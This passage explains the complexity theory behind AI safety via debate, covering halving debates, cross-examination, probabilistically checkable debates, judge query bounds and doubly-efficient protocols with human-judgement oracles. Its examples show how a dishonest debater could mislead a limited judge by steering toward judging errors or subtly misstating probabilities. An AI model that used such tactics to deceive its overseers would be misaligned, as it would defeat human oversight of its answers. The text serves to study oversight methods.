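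A complete strategy for Alice is a tree, as Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) explain in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*. The tree has one branch wherever she moves and a branch for each possible choice wherever Bob moves. In the small formula, her winning strategy has two leaves, one for each of Bob's choices. In a formula with 100 variables that the debaters set in turn, it has 2^50 leaves, about 10^15. No judge could read that many leaves to check that the strategy always wins. But Bob's strategy is a tree of the same kind, and the two trees have exactly one path in common. The judge reads that path, which contains 100 values, and evaluates the formula once.

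Deciding whether a quantified formula is true is a PSPACE-complete problem. This means that the problem is in PSPACE and that a polynomial-time algorithm can translate any question from any PSPACE problem into a quantified formula that is true exactly when the answer is yes. The judge can therefore translate q into a formula, let Alice and Bob set its variables, and check the result. Irving and colleagues' proof takes two sentences because it uses the textbook fact that this problem is PSPACE-complete.

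### Halving a long computation

The translation is possible because two debaters can settle any dispute about a computation that fits into a small memory. Take a machine with S cells of memory. Its configuration at any moment consists of the contents of its memory, its internal state and the position it is reading, which together determine what it does next. It has at most 2^(cS) configurations, for some constant c. A machine that returned to an earlier configuration would loop forever, so one that always finishes does so within T = 2^(cS) steps. We can also have the machine clear its memory before it answers yes and then remain in the same configuration, so that there is only one final configuration for yes.

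Alice claims that the machine gets from its starting configuration A to the final configuration B in T steps. She has to write down the machine's configuration M after T/2 steps. Bob then disputes either the half from A to M or the half from M to B, and Alice has to state the middle of that half. After cS rounds, one step is left, and the judge checks it against the machine's rules.

If Alice's claim is true, she can always give the true middle, and then both halves are true. If it is false, no choice of M makes both halves true, because a machine that goes from A to M and then from M to B has gone from A to B. Bob therefore always has a false half to dispute, and the debate ends at a step that breaks the machine's rules.

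The five-state machine from the amplification example follows the rule 1→3, 3→4, 4→2, 2→5, 5→1. If it starts in state 1, it is in state 2 after eight steps. Suppose Alice claims it is in state 5.

| Steps in dispute | Alice's claim | Middle state she gives | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | From 1 to 5 | 1, at step 4 | 0 to 4 |
| 0 to 4 | From 1 to 1 | 4, at step 2 | 2 to 4 |
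| 2 to 4 | From 4 to 1 | 5, at step 3 | 2 to 3 |

Alice now has to claim that the machine goes from state 4 to state 5 in one step. The judge looks up the rule, sees that 4 leads to 2, and declares Bob the winner. Alice's first answer was clever because the machine does get from 1 to 5 in four steps, but it made the first half of the computation false.

The same debate can determine whether the background service with 100 bits of state enters its failure state within 2^100 steps. If we change the service so that it stays in the failure state once it fails, we can ask whether it is in that state after 2^100 steps. The debate takes 100 rounds, in which Alice writes about 10,000 bits in total and Bob writes 100. The judge simulates one step out of roughly 10^30.

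A debate generally takes on the order of S rounds, with messages of about S symbols each, so its length grows with S². For a problem that needs n³ cells of memory, that is about n⁶ symbols, which is long but still polynomial. At any moment, the judge needs to consider only the two ends of the disputed stretch, Alice's midpoint and Bob's choice. Irving and colleagues note that the PSPACE result still holds for a judge who can follow only a few consecutive statements at a time. However, halving requires a machine that makes no random choices, since Alice could otherwise pick a lucky outcome at every step.

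We can also write the debate as a formula. Let Reach(A, B, t) be the statement that the machine gets from A to B in t steps. Then

Reach(A, B, t) is true exactly when there is an M such that Reach(C, D, t/2) is true for both (C, D) = (A, M) and (C, D) = (M, B).

With "for both", each halving adds only a few symbols, because the formula needs just one copy of the shorter statement. Writing "Reach(A, M, t/2) and Reach(M, B, t/2)" would be more natural, but it contains two copies, so 100 halvings would produce 2^100 copies. The last halving leaves a statement about a single step, which a short formula can express in terms of the bits of C and D. This yields the quantified formula that the judge needs. "For both" stands for Bob's choice, so the formula stays short for the same reason that the debate does.

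### Why debate of this kind reaches no further

A cleverer polynomial-time judge cannot take this game beyond PSPACE, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can always work out who wins. It searches the game tree depth-first, following one line of play to the end, running H to find the winner, and then going back to try the next message. On Alice's turns it records a win for her as soon as it finds one continuation that she wins, while on Bob's turns she must win every continuation.

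For the small formula, an algorithm that tries "true" before "false" starts with x, y and z all true, which Bob wins. It changes z to false, and Alice wins, so she can win when y is true. It then tries y false with z true, and Alice wins again. She can therefore win with x true whichever value y takes, so the formula is true. The algorithm checks only three of the eight leaves and never holds more than one line of play in memory.

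Suppose a debate has k moves of up to m bits each. The algorithm stores the current line of play, which takes at most km bits, and a short note for each move about the results so far. It also needs memory to run H, but H runs in polynomial time and so can use only polynomially many cells. The total memory is therefore polynomial, although the algorithm may have to run H about 2^(km) times.

Debates of this kind therefore solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. Demirci and colleagues list the results for other limits on the judge. If the judge has only logarithmic memory but unlimited time, debate solves exactly the problems in P. With polynomial memory and unlimited time, it solves exactly those in the exponential-time class EXP, as does HCH with short messages and unlimited depth.

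Fortnow describes checkers on an N × N board, where the question is which side can force a win from a given position. If the number of turns has a polynomial limit, this problem is PSPACE-complete, and the debaters can settle it by playing the game while the judge checks the rules. The usual rules have no such limit, and John Michael Robson showed in 1984 that without one the problem is among the hardest in EXP. No debate of polynomial length can then settle it unless PSPACE equals EXP.

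The depth-first argument requires both debaters to see everything and the judge to read the whole debate. It does not cover games where the judge questions the debaters separately or reads only a few places in an exponentially long transcript.

### A result from 1981

Complexity theorists proved all of this long before anyone proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Chandra and Stockmeyer, and separately Kozen, presented early versions at the same conference in 1976. Their joint 1981 paper, *Alternation*, studies machines that can branch in two ways. At an "existential" step the machine accepts if at least one branch accepts, and at a "universal" step it accepts only if all of them do. Alice chooses the branch at existential steps, and Bob chooses it at universal ones.

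They proved that such machines solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that ordinary machines solve in polynomial memory. In one direction, such a machine simulates an ordinary one by guessing a middle configuration of its computation and then checking both halves, a technique that Walter Savitch had developed for a related theorem. In the other direction, an ordinary machine evaluates the tree depth-first.

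Chandra and colleagues also described their machines as a form of parallel computing. Each process starts several others, waits for them to return yes or no, and combines the answers with an AND or an OR. A process communicates only with the one that started it and the ones it starts. The resulting tree of processes is very close to an HCH tree with yes-or-no answers. Irving and colleagues match debate to the definition of PSPACE as adversarial games of polynomial length, and amplification to its definition as recursion of polynomial depth. The 1981 paper by Chandra and colleagues already contains both definitions.

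The vocabulary of debate also predates the AI proposal. Condon and colleagues wrote about "debate systems" in the 1990s. Drucker states the PSPACE theorem in those terms in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* and credits it to the papers of 1976 and 1981. Fortnow's 2005 survey explains the theorem with two players who take turns writing bits and a polynomial-time judge who picks the winner. Irving and colleagues' contribution was to put a person in the judge's place and use the verdicts to train a model.

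### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They conclude only that the judge's weakness need not in itself limit what debate can teach. In principle, the only limits could be the models' capacity and our ability to train them. This conclusion depends on conditions that people and trained models may not meet.

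The theorem requires the debaters to play optimally and puts no limit on their computing power. In prime counting, for example, Bob has to know which half is false, and one wrong choice can lose him the debate. Irving and colleagues accept that no practical system will play optimally. They hope that debaters who come close will still try to be honest and only miss some arguments, but they say this hope is far from a solid argument.

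The judge must never make a mistake at a leaf that the debaters can reach. Suppose the judge of the small formula misreads one of the eight leaves, the one with x true, y false and z true, and gives it to Bob. Bob now answers x true with y false and wins whatever Alice does, so the verdict is wrong. A mistake at the leaf with x and y true and z false would do the same. Mistakes at any of the other six leaves would not change the verdict, because Alice can avoid them. With random play, a judge who misread one leaf in a billion would hardly ever be wrong. But in a tree of 2^100 leaves, that judge would misread about 10^21 of them, and optimal debaters would try to force the debate into one of those.

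The problem must also have a precise definition. Under the theorem, every problem has a judge, but different problems may need different judges, so one person may not be able to judge them all. This makes little difference for PSPACE problems, since anyone who can follow rules to translate a question and check a formula can judge them. Irving and colleagues infer that beyond some level of judging ability, debate is limited mainly by the models. But the translation starts from a program that solves the problem, however slowly, and questions about what users will like have no such program. Irving and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over when debaters rely on powerful informal reasoning or when people cannot formalise their criteria for judging.

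The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the winning strategies. Irving and colleagues know of no theory that explains why self-play should converge to optimal play. If honest debaters forget how to expose lies, one possible remedy is to have the current model play against earlier versions of itself. Irving and colleagues add that this is not guaranteed to work. It is also not always necessary, since the first version of AlphaGo used such a pool of opponents but later versions managed without one.

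## How little of a debate the judge needs to read

The judge in the PSPACE theorem reads every message, and together the messages can total about n⁶ symbols. At n = 100 that is a trillion symbols, which is too many for a person to process, though a computer can.

The judge's running time counts every step of the judge's work, while the amount inspected counts only the places the judge looks at in the question and in the transcript, the written record of the debate. In the halving debate about the background service, a judge who waits until the end can read Bob's 100 choices, work out which step is still in dispute, and look up the two 100-bit states that Alice gave for that step. The judge then reads only 300 bits out of about 10,100, and nothing else Alice wrote affects the verdict.

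The question itself may also be too long to read. Irving and colleagues give the whole internet and a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky as examples. They let the debaters reveal small parts of such a question, provided nobody can fake the parts.

### Questioning copies that cannot confer

Researchers use "cross-examination" for two procedures. In the first, which Barnes and colleagues introduced to deal with ambiguous words, one debater questions separate copies of the other. In the second, Alice writes out a long computation and the judge checks one place that Bob chooses. Both procedures stop Alice from adapting her answer to the challenge.

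Barnes and colleagues claim that, in theory, questioning copies of a debater extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of problems where every yes answer has a witness, possibly exponentially long, that an exponential-time algorithm can check.

Suppose a short program defines a network of 2^100 points by computing whether any two points are linked. Alice claims that three colours are enough to colour the network so that no two linked points match. Her witness is a list of 2^100 colours, one for each point. Nobody could read the whole list, but anyone can check a single pair.

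A network of four points, with a link between every two, shows why the copies must be separate. Three colours are not enough here, because two of the four points must share a colour. But if Bob asks Alice herself about any one pair, she can name two different colours. If he instead asks one copy of Alice for the colour of one point and another copy for the colour of a second, neither copy knows which pair he has in mind, so both have to answer from the same list. Every possible list gives some pair the same colour, and when Bob asks about that pair, both copies name that colour.

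The copies could choose colours at random instead. Bob would then ask several of them the same question. If each copy says red or green with equal probability, the chance that ten copies all agree is 1 in 512, and a single disagreement shows the judge that Alice has no list.

This also explains why the usual upper limit of PSPACE does not apply. That limit relies on an algorithm that erases each line of play from memory before trying the next. With separate copies, Alice must give the same answer about a point in every line of play, and an algorithm that stored all these answers could need exponential memory.

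Babai, Fortnow and Lund had already used separate questioning in 1991, when they proved that a judge can settle every problem in NEXP by questioning two parties who cannot communicate, even if both want to deceive the judge. Their proof turns the question into algebra, and the judge has to evaluate formulas at values other than true and false. If a formula contains a person's opinion, the judge has no way to ask for that opinion at such a value. The version with copies avoids the algebra but requires Alice and Bob to be rivals. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also cites a 1997 model by Feige and Kilian in which rival debaters communicate privately with the judge.

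The NEXP claim assumes that Bob can predict what Alice's copies will say, which Barnes and colleagues justify by making Alice and Bob copies of the same model. They suspect that the game has no stable pair of strategies, because Alice wants to agree with her copies while remaining unpredictable to Bob, who is another copy. Prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol for debaters with limited computing power, dropped counterarguments. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists a related open problem of whether researchers can bring them back, along with cross-examination.

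### Reading a few bits at random

A transcript can replace the copies if it is short enough to write down, because Alice cannot change a written entry after seeing Bob's challenge. The judge can then check a few entries and ignore the rest.

The judge could choose the entries at random. In a debate about a quantified formula, it could pick one clause and read the values of its variables, at most three of them. But if the formula has a million clauses and Bob has made just one of them false, the judge has only a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

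Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor proved in 1995 that a polynomial-time algorithm can translate any PSPACE question into a formula without this weakness. If the right answer is yes, Alice can make every clause true. If it is no, Bob can make at least a fixed fraction ε of the clauses false, however long the formula is. The judge reads three bits and catches a false claim with probability at least ε. If ε were 10 per cent, 132 such checks on one transcript would miss a false claim less than once in a million debates. The judge would read only 396 bits, however long the transcript is. The theorem guarantees only that some fixed ε exists, and it may be much smaller than 10 per cent.

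Debates in this form are called probabilistically checkable debates. They rely on redundancy, as error-correcting codes do, so one false claim causes errors in a large part of the record. Drucker describes the original construction as roughly requiring each debater to repeat all previous moves with every new one. This alone squares the length of the debate, and Drucker estimates that the whole method at least cubes the size of the problem, even with the best modern tools.

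Drucker's own construction gives a much shorter debate. If the original judge is a circuit with s gates, the new debate has about s bits, apart from logarithmic factors. The debaters have to encode their moves with a code by Braverman and Rao that lets two people hold a conversation even if an adversary corrupts nearly an eighth of the bits. Alice then adds a proof that the original judge would have accepted the transcript, and the new judge checks a few random bits of the transcript and the proof. When the right answer is no, Bob can force a transcript that differs, in a fixed fraction of its places, from every transcript the original judge would accept, so Alice's proof has a noticeable chance of failing the check.

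A person could follow these checking rules but would learn nothing about the subject from three bits of code. When the record is not encoded, it also helps to let the debaters choose which parts the judge reads. Irving and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels of the digit, with 59.4 per cent accuracy. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent, even though the liar could argue for whichever wrong digit worked best. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent.

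### Bob points to one gate

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues study how little a judge needs to read when Bob chooses where the judge reads and the judge uses no randomness. They call this minimum the debate query complexity.

Let f be a function that takes a question of n bits and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. Both debaters know the question and take turns writing bits for a fixed number of rounds. The judge then reads bits of the question or the transcript one at a time, and may use the bits already read to choose the next one. The debate query complexity of f is the smallest number ℓ such that, in some debate of this kind, the judge never reads more than ℓ bits and the honest debater can always win. The definition doesn't limit the length of the transcript.

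The first bound uses a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the debaters move down from the output to a single bit of the question, choosing one input at each gate. The judge reads one bit per level, plus the bit at the bottom. This works well for shallow circuits, but a circuit for 1,000-bit questions might have a million gates on 1,000 levels, and the judge would then read 1,001 bits.

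Cross-examination reduces this to 23. For a circuit with s gates, the judge never has to read more than

log₂(s) + 3 bits.

Alice, who claims that the output is 1, writes down the value of every gate. Bob then writes the number of one gate. The judge reads this number, which is log₂(s) bits long, then reads Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. Bob wins if the gate's value does not follow from its inputs, or if he named the output gate and Alice wrote 0 for it. Otherwise Alice wins.

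If the right answer is yes, Alice writes the true values and Bob has no error to point to. Suppose instead that the right answer is no and Alice writes 1 at the output. She cannot change the bits of the question, so if every gate's value followed from its inputs, we could work up from those bits and find that every gate had its true value. The output would then be 0, but Alice wrote 1. So at least one gate's value does not follow from its inputs, and Bob names that gate.

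Suppose a circuit has three gates and the question is 1, 0, 1, 0. Gate 1 is the AND of the first two bits, gate 2 is the AND of the last two, and gate 3, the output, is the OR of gates 1 and 2. All three gates have the true value 0. Alice has four ways to claim an output of 1.

| Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 | Gate that Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3, because 0 OR 0 is 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, because 1 AND 0 is 0 |
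| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2, because 1 AND 0 is 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 |

As in prime counting, Alice can only move the error. The method doesn't reduce the judge's reading here, because the judge reads five bits and the whole question has only four.

For a circuit with 2^30 gates, Alice writes 1,073,741,824 bits, which would take 34 years to read at one bit per second. Bob writes 30 bits to name a gate. The judge reads those 30 bits and three of Alice's, 33 in all. The verdict depends only on whether Alice's three bits are consistent with each other. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit to what the judge reads.

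### What the judge can settle with O(log n) bits

The same method works on the judge's own computation. After any debate between Alice and Bob, Alice writes out, gate by gate, how the original judge would have decided it. Bob names one gate, and a new judge checks it. If the original judge was a circuit with m gates, the new judge reads at most log₂(m) + 3 bits.

A polynomial-time judge has a circuit with at most about n^c gates for some fixed c, so the new judge reads about c × log₂(n) + 3 bits. Every PSPACE problem has a debate with a polynomial-time judge, so reading O(log n) bits, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log n, is enough for all of PSPACE.

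Repeating the method doesn't further reduce the number of bits the judge reads. A judge who reads ℓ bits, using each to choose the next, may need a circuit with about 2^ℓ gates. The method requires reading the logarithm of the number of gates plus three, or about ℓ + 3 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debates in which the judge makes O(log n) reads can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the algorithm also receives an advice string of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself. The advice is needed because debate query complexity treats each length separately, so the judge for 100-bit questions need not resemble the judge for 101-bit questions. Advice can contain information that no program could compute, such as one bit for each n recording whether the nth computer program ever halts.

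To prove the other direction, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the places a judge might read. A judge who reads a × log₂(n) bits in each debate can read fewer than n^a different places across all possible debates. The debaters can skip any round in which the judge would never read either bit, because the honest debater can imagine some reply from the opponent and continue. This leaves a transcript of polynomial length. The judge's procedure then fits into a table of polynomial size, which can serve as the advice.

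### Why the judge needs at least log n bits

Suppose f depends on all n bits of the question, meaning that for each bit there is some question where flipping it changes the right answer. Across all possible debates, a judge who reads ℓ bits in each can look at fewer than 2^ℓ different positions. If a bit of the question is not among them, flipping it cannot change the verdict, even when it should. So 2^ℓ must be larger than n, and the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits.

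Deciding whether a question contains an odd number of 1s nearly meets this limit. A circuit can do it with n − 1 gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. For a million-bit question, the judge needs at least 20 reads, and 23 are enough.

For a million-bit question, the judge needs at least around 20 reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that this is enough however complex the problem is, which is too optimistic. If the original judge has n³ gates, where n is the number of bits in the question, their theorem gives 63 reads. Outside PSPACE/poly the number can be far higher, and most functions need nearly n reads, because there are many more functions than judges who read only a few bits.

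Random choices do not help much by this measure. A judge who tosses coins and is right at least two-thirds of the time still needs log₂(n) − 3 reads. This does not conflict with the result of Condon and colleagues, who let the judge read the whole question and count only the bits read from the debate, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues count both.

It would be very hard to prove that a familiar problem needs many more reads. A problem with a circuit of s gates never needs more than log₂(s) + 3 reads, so if someone showed that a problem in NP needs at least log₂(n) + 6, every circuit for that problem would need at least 8n gates. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the best lower bound proved for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5n. For a million-bit question, raising the minimum from 20 reads to 26 would therefore be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Either every problem with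 an efficient algorithm needs very few reads, or counting reads is a new way to prove that some problems need large circuits.

### Judges who see a sliding window

A judge may also read a whole halving debate but remember only the three most recent statements. Alice then has to restate both ends of the disputed stretch each time she gives a new midpoint. If she changes either end, Bob stops the debate while her old statement, his choice and her new statement are all still in view. If he stops it without cause, the judge can see from the same three statements that he is wrong. Three statements are therefore enough, provided each has room for three states of the machine.

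Demirci and colleagues study a stricter limit, where the judge reads the debate once from beginning to end with very little memory. With a fixed amount of memory and no coin tosses, the judge can settle only very simple problems, such as whether a text contains an even number of commas. If it can also toss a fixed number of coins, it can settle every problem in P. With logarithmic memory, polynomial time and a logarithmic number of coin tosses, it can settle every problem in PSPACE.

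*Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) improves the result for P. The debaters simulate a machine that reads the question in several places at once, and Alice reports what it reads at each place. The judge secretly picks one place and checks her reports about it. If she lies about another place, Bob concedes the round and the judge starts again with a new random choice. With four places, Gezer's formula gives 35 rounds and 70 coin tosses for an error rate of at most 1 per cent, however long the question is. Earlier versions could not reduce the error this far if debates that never end also counted as errors.

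### A bit is not a human judgement

Reading 33 bits takes the judge little work, but someone still has to produce and store the other billion. The judge must also apply a rule that gives the type and inputs of any gate, and the count of bits read does not include that work.

The debaters in these theorems still have unlimited computing power. For a circuit of 2^30 gates this hardly matters, because Bob can run the circuit himself and compare his values with Alice's. The PSPACE result requires more computing power, because both debaters have to play the original debate optimally before Alice writes out the judge's computation. Cross-examination protocols with polynomial-time debaters need further conditions.

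Applying the method to the judge's own computation also requires a circuit for the judge, and nobody has one for a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so few reads are enough when the judge is a system the debaters cannot inspect, such as a large language model, and whether debates between real models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

Other theoretical work counts human judgements instead of bits. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that any computation can query in one step, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also counts one query as one judgement. Answering a query can take far more work than checking a gate. The question "Will customers mind if a failed payment takes a minute to go through?" takes about 550 bits to store as plain text, and a reviewer would have to know something about the customers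 to answer it. Bob can still save the reviewer work by pointing to one answer that Alice has wrongly attributed to them, so that they only have to consider that question.

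## Debaters with limited computing power

The debates behind the PSPACE theorem can require an exponential amount of work from the honest debater. Suppose the background service with 100 bits of state starts in an even-numbered state, every step changes the state by an even amount, and the failure state is odd. Alice can see that the service never fails. But in the halving debate she has to give all 100 bits of the state after 2^99 steps, and she knows only that the last bit is 0. Simulating that many steps at a billion per second would take about 20 trillion years. If she guesses, both halves of her claim are almost certainly false, so Bob can dispute either one and win, even though she was right about the service.

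A model trained on such verdicts would learn to avoid true answers it cannot defend. In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that the honest debater be able to win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

### Human judgement as a black box

They also count human judgements separately from other work. To do this, they model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that programs can query but not inspect. The oracle is a function O that takes an l-bit query z and returns one bit, 1 for yes or 0 for no, in a single step. It can also stand for search results or sensor readings.

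Their main example is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. A researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and writes a plan:

1. Search the literature for studies on the subject.
2. Drop any study with a clear methodological flaw, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks.
3. Combine the remaining results with a standard statistical model.
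4. Look for reasons why the studies differ.

The plan is the program M, and the existing literature is its input x. Much of the plan is mechanical, but people have to judge whether a flaw is "clear". When M needs that judgment, it sends the oracle a query containing the text of the study.

Alice, Bob and the judge can all query the oracle. A debater's query represents a model predicting, from its training, what a person would say. When the judge queries the oracle, a real person answers. Only the judge's queries take human time, so training can cover very long computations as long as the judge makes few queries. After training, nobody asks a person, and users accept Alice's output unless Bob objects to it.

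### Why one debater and a judge with coins are not enough

In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the right answer to any PSPACE problem, provided the judge can toss coins. Complexity theorists write this as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs. Bob may therefore seem unnecessary, and training only one model would avoid the problem of making sure its opponent was equally strong.

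The method turns logic into algebra. Suppose the question is how many of the four possible settings of x and y make "x or y" true. The right answer is 3, but Alice says 4. The judge writes 1 for true, 0 for false, and x + y − xy for "x or y". This polynomial gives the right value when x and y are 0 or 1, and is also defined for all other numbers.

1. Alice has to give a formula in x for the total over both values of y. The true formula is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To defend 4 she needs another formula, such as 2x + 1.
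2. The judge picks x at random from 0 to 100, say 7. Alice's formula gives 15 there, and the true one gives 8. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the judge was very unlikely to pick a number where they agree.
3. Alice now has to give a formula in y whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 15, such as 7 + y. The judge picks y at random, say 5, and her formula gives 12.
4. The judge works out the polynomial at x = 7 and y = 5, gets 7 + 5 − 35 = −23, and rejects Alice's claim.

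Alice avoids being caught only if one of the judge's two random numbers falls where her line crosses the true one. The chance of this is less than 2 per cent. Shamir's proof extends this idea to formulas with "there is" and "for all".

The last step requires evaluating "x or y" at x = 7 and y = 5. Like the algebra of Babai, Fortnow and Lund, this step fails when the formula includes a person's opinion, because nobody can judge a study whose text is encoded with numbers like 7 and 5 instead of zeros and ones.

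A cleverer proof would not help, because IP = PSPACE is false for some black boxes. Suppose a box gives a fixed yes or no to each of the 2^100 possible 100-bit queries, and the question is whether the number of yeses is odd. An algorithm with little memory can answer this by making the queries one at a time. Now suppose the number is odd and Alice convinces the judge of this. If we flip one of the box's answers, the number becomes even, but Alice can behave exactly as before. The judge can notice only by making the query whose answer we flipped. If the judge makes a million queries, we can choose which answer to flip so that the chance of this is below 1 in 10^24. So if an honest Alice can convince this judge, a dishonest Alice can fool the judge with almost the same probability.

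With Bob, the problem is easy again, because the debaters can halve the set of queries each round, as they did with the 1,000 switches. After 100 rounds only one query is left, and the judge asks the box that query. The argument doesn't depend on what is inside the box, so it works for every box. Theorists say such a proof relativises. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that researchers at UK AISI consider this property necessary for any interactive proof result to be relevant to AI safety.

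### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate protocol by three numbers: the honest debater's running time, the judge's running time, and the number q of queries the judge makes to the oracle. The protocol must also satisfy two conditions, for some fixed probabilities c above one half and s below it:

- If the right answer is yes, an Alice who follows the protocol wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
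- If the right answer is no and Bob follows the protocol, Alice wins with probability at most s, whatever she does.

A debate is doubly efficient if the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less. The dishonest debater is not held to this polynomial limit. The judge's running time is roughly proportional to the length of the question and of one query, and the number of queries should ideally stay the same however long the computation is.

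The first protocol is the halving debate again. Let M take T steps and use S cells of memory. Alice runs M once, which gives her every midpoint she may have to state. To test a midpoint, Bob runs M from the start of the disputed stretch to its middle. If he arrives at a different state, he disputes the first half. Otherwise, he disputes the second. He simulates T/2 steps, then T/4, and so on, fewer than T in total. For a computation of 2^30 steps with 10,000 bits of memory, Alice states 30 midpoints, or 300,000 bits, and the judge checks one step. If that step is a query, the judge asks a person.

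The only new part of this protocol is the limit on T. The honest debaters can now carry out their part because T is polynomial in the length of the question instead of something like 2^100.

The second protocol uses cross-examination, so the judge checks only the step that Bob names in Alice's written computation. In the caffeine example, suppose the search finds 3,000 studies. Alice lists them all and predicts whether a person would see a clear flaw in each. Bob objects that she dropped study 1,742 for a flaw that nobody would call clear. One person reads that study and decides the debate. Without Bob, people would have to read every study to be sure of the result. The judge also no longer has to read 10,000-bit memory states, only the entries that the disputed step depends on. For a query, these are the l bits of the query itself.

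Both protocols assume that somebody has already written the plan. In a third version, the researcher asks only whether caffeine improves learning, and Alice has to produce a witness w, which consists of the plan and a justification for every step. The program M now consists of two instructions: check that every step of the plan is clearly justified, then carry it out. The debate proceeds as before, but Bob can now object to a step of the justification as well as to the handling of a study.

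This covers any problem whose solutions people could check given enough time, which includes most of what people would want from a capable model. However, the honest debater's time limit does not include the time needed to find w. If a good plan exists but Alice doesn't think of it, she loses even if her answer is right.

### When people disagree about a study

So far the oracle gives one fixed answer to each query, but real raters disagree. For example, perhaps three out of four would say that a given study has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this disagreement with a stochastic oracle, which answers each query by an independent random draw. In this example, each draw has a 75 per cent chance of being yes.

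Simple halving fails in this setting. If Alice and Bob each simulate the meta-analysis with random answers, they will soon disagree about which studies it includes. Bob's midpoint will then differ from Alice's even though neither has made a mistake, and he can't tell which half to dispute. A dishonest Alice can also choose the random answers that favor her. Suppose raters are evenly split on whether each of 20 studies that found no benefit from caffeine is flawed, and she records all 20 as flawed. The chance of this outcome is about one in a million, but each answer is possible on its own, so Bob has no single step to object to.

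The protocol for noisy judgement makes Alice commit to probabilities and leaves the outcomes to chance. At each step:

1. Alice states the probability p that the next bit of the computation is 1, given the bits so far. For the study above, she should say 0.75.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, through separate copies, so that neither can adapt to the other's choice. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. For example, 0.62 and 0.81 make 1.43, which leaves 0.43.
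3. If the result is at most p, the next bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Since 0.43 is below 0.75, they record the study as flawed.
4. Bob may now stop the debate and claim that p was wrong. The judge then puts the question to many raters and rules for Alice if the share who say yes is close enough to p.

If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit of the computation is the verdict. As long as one debater picks a number uniformly at random, the result in step 2 is uniformly random, so a dishonest debater cannot influence it. Bob also gains nothing by stopping after an unlucky draw, because the judge checks the probability, not the outcome.

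Alice can still misstate every probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect. Suppose the plan accepts a conclusion only if raters find no flaw in any of 1,000 studies, and each study has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being called flawed. The plan then accepts with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent. If Alice says 0 instead of 0.001 each time, the plan always accepts.

To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that M is K-Lipschitz. This means that changing the oracle's probabilities by at most δ on every query changes the probability that M outputs 1 by less than K × δ. In the example, a shift of 0.001 changed the result by about 0.63, so K is at least 632. K can be much smaller if M takes a majority vote. If M uses 1,001 judgements and each is a yes with probability 0.9, all of these probabilities would have to fall by about 0.4 to overturn the result, and K is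 between 2 and 3 for such clear cases.

The table gives the cost of each protocol, leaving out constant factors.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | 1 |
| Cross-examination | T log T | l log T | 1 |
| Noisy judgement | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

Every program that takes T steps is K-Lipschitz for some K proportional to T. But with K that large, the judge would need to make about T² judgements, far more than it takes to run the program with human answers throughout. The protocol saves human work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T, and it is most useful when K doesn't grow at all.

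### Twenty million opinions

Even then, the constant factors are enormous. The published protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up to a whole number, and has the judge collect

r = 192 × d² × log 100

judgements when Bob stops the debate, where log is the natural logarithm. For K = 1, d is 150 and r is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million. All of these people would answer the same question about the same study. At a minute each, they would work for about 166 years of full-time work in total.

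The judge needs so many raters because Alice loses if their share differs from her probability by 1/(4d) or more, which is a sixth of a percentage point for K = 1. If she says 75 per cent, the raters' share has to fall between 74.83 and 75.17 per cent. The number is so large partly because the proof uses a loose bound, and a standard normal approximation gives about two million raters for the same precision and confidence. But whatever bound is used, halving the tolerance takes four times as many raters.

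The theorem also guarantees only that the right side wins with probability at least 3/5. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority raises this to about 98 per cent, but each repetition may require another 20 million judgements. If a program needs fewer than 20 million human judgements, running it once with real raters would take less human work than judging a debate about it.

These figures come from the printed protocol. The paper also refers to a Lean version of the theorem, which has somewhat different constants, and advises readers who are unsure to trust those, so the 20 million is only a rough indication of scale. According to its documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version proves that the protocol gives the right verdicts and measures running time only in oracle queries. It also replaces the joint coin-tossing with an outside source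 of randomness. Irving (2023) called the paper "just a baby step" when he announced the code in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*.

### One debater, when a few wrong answers do not matter

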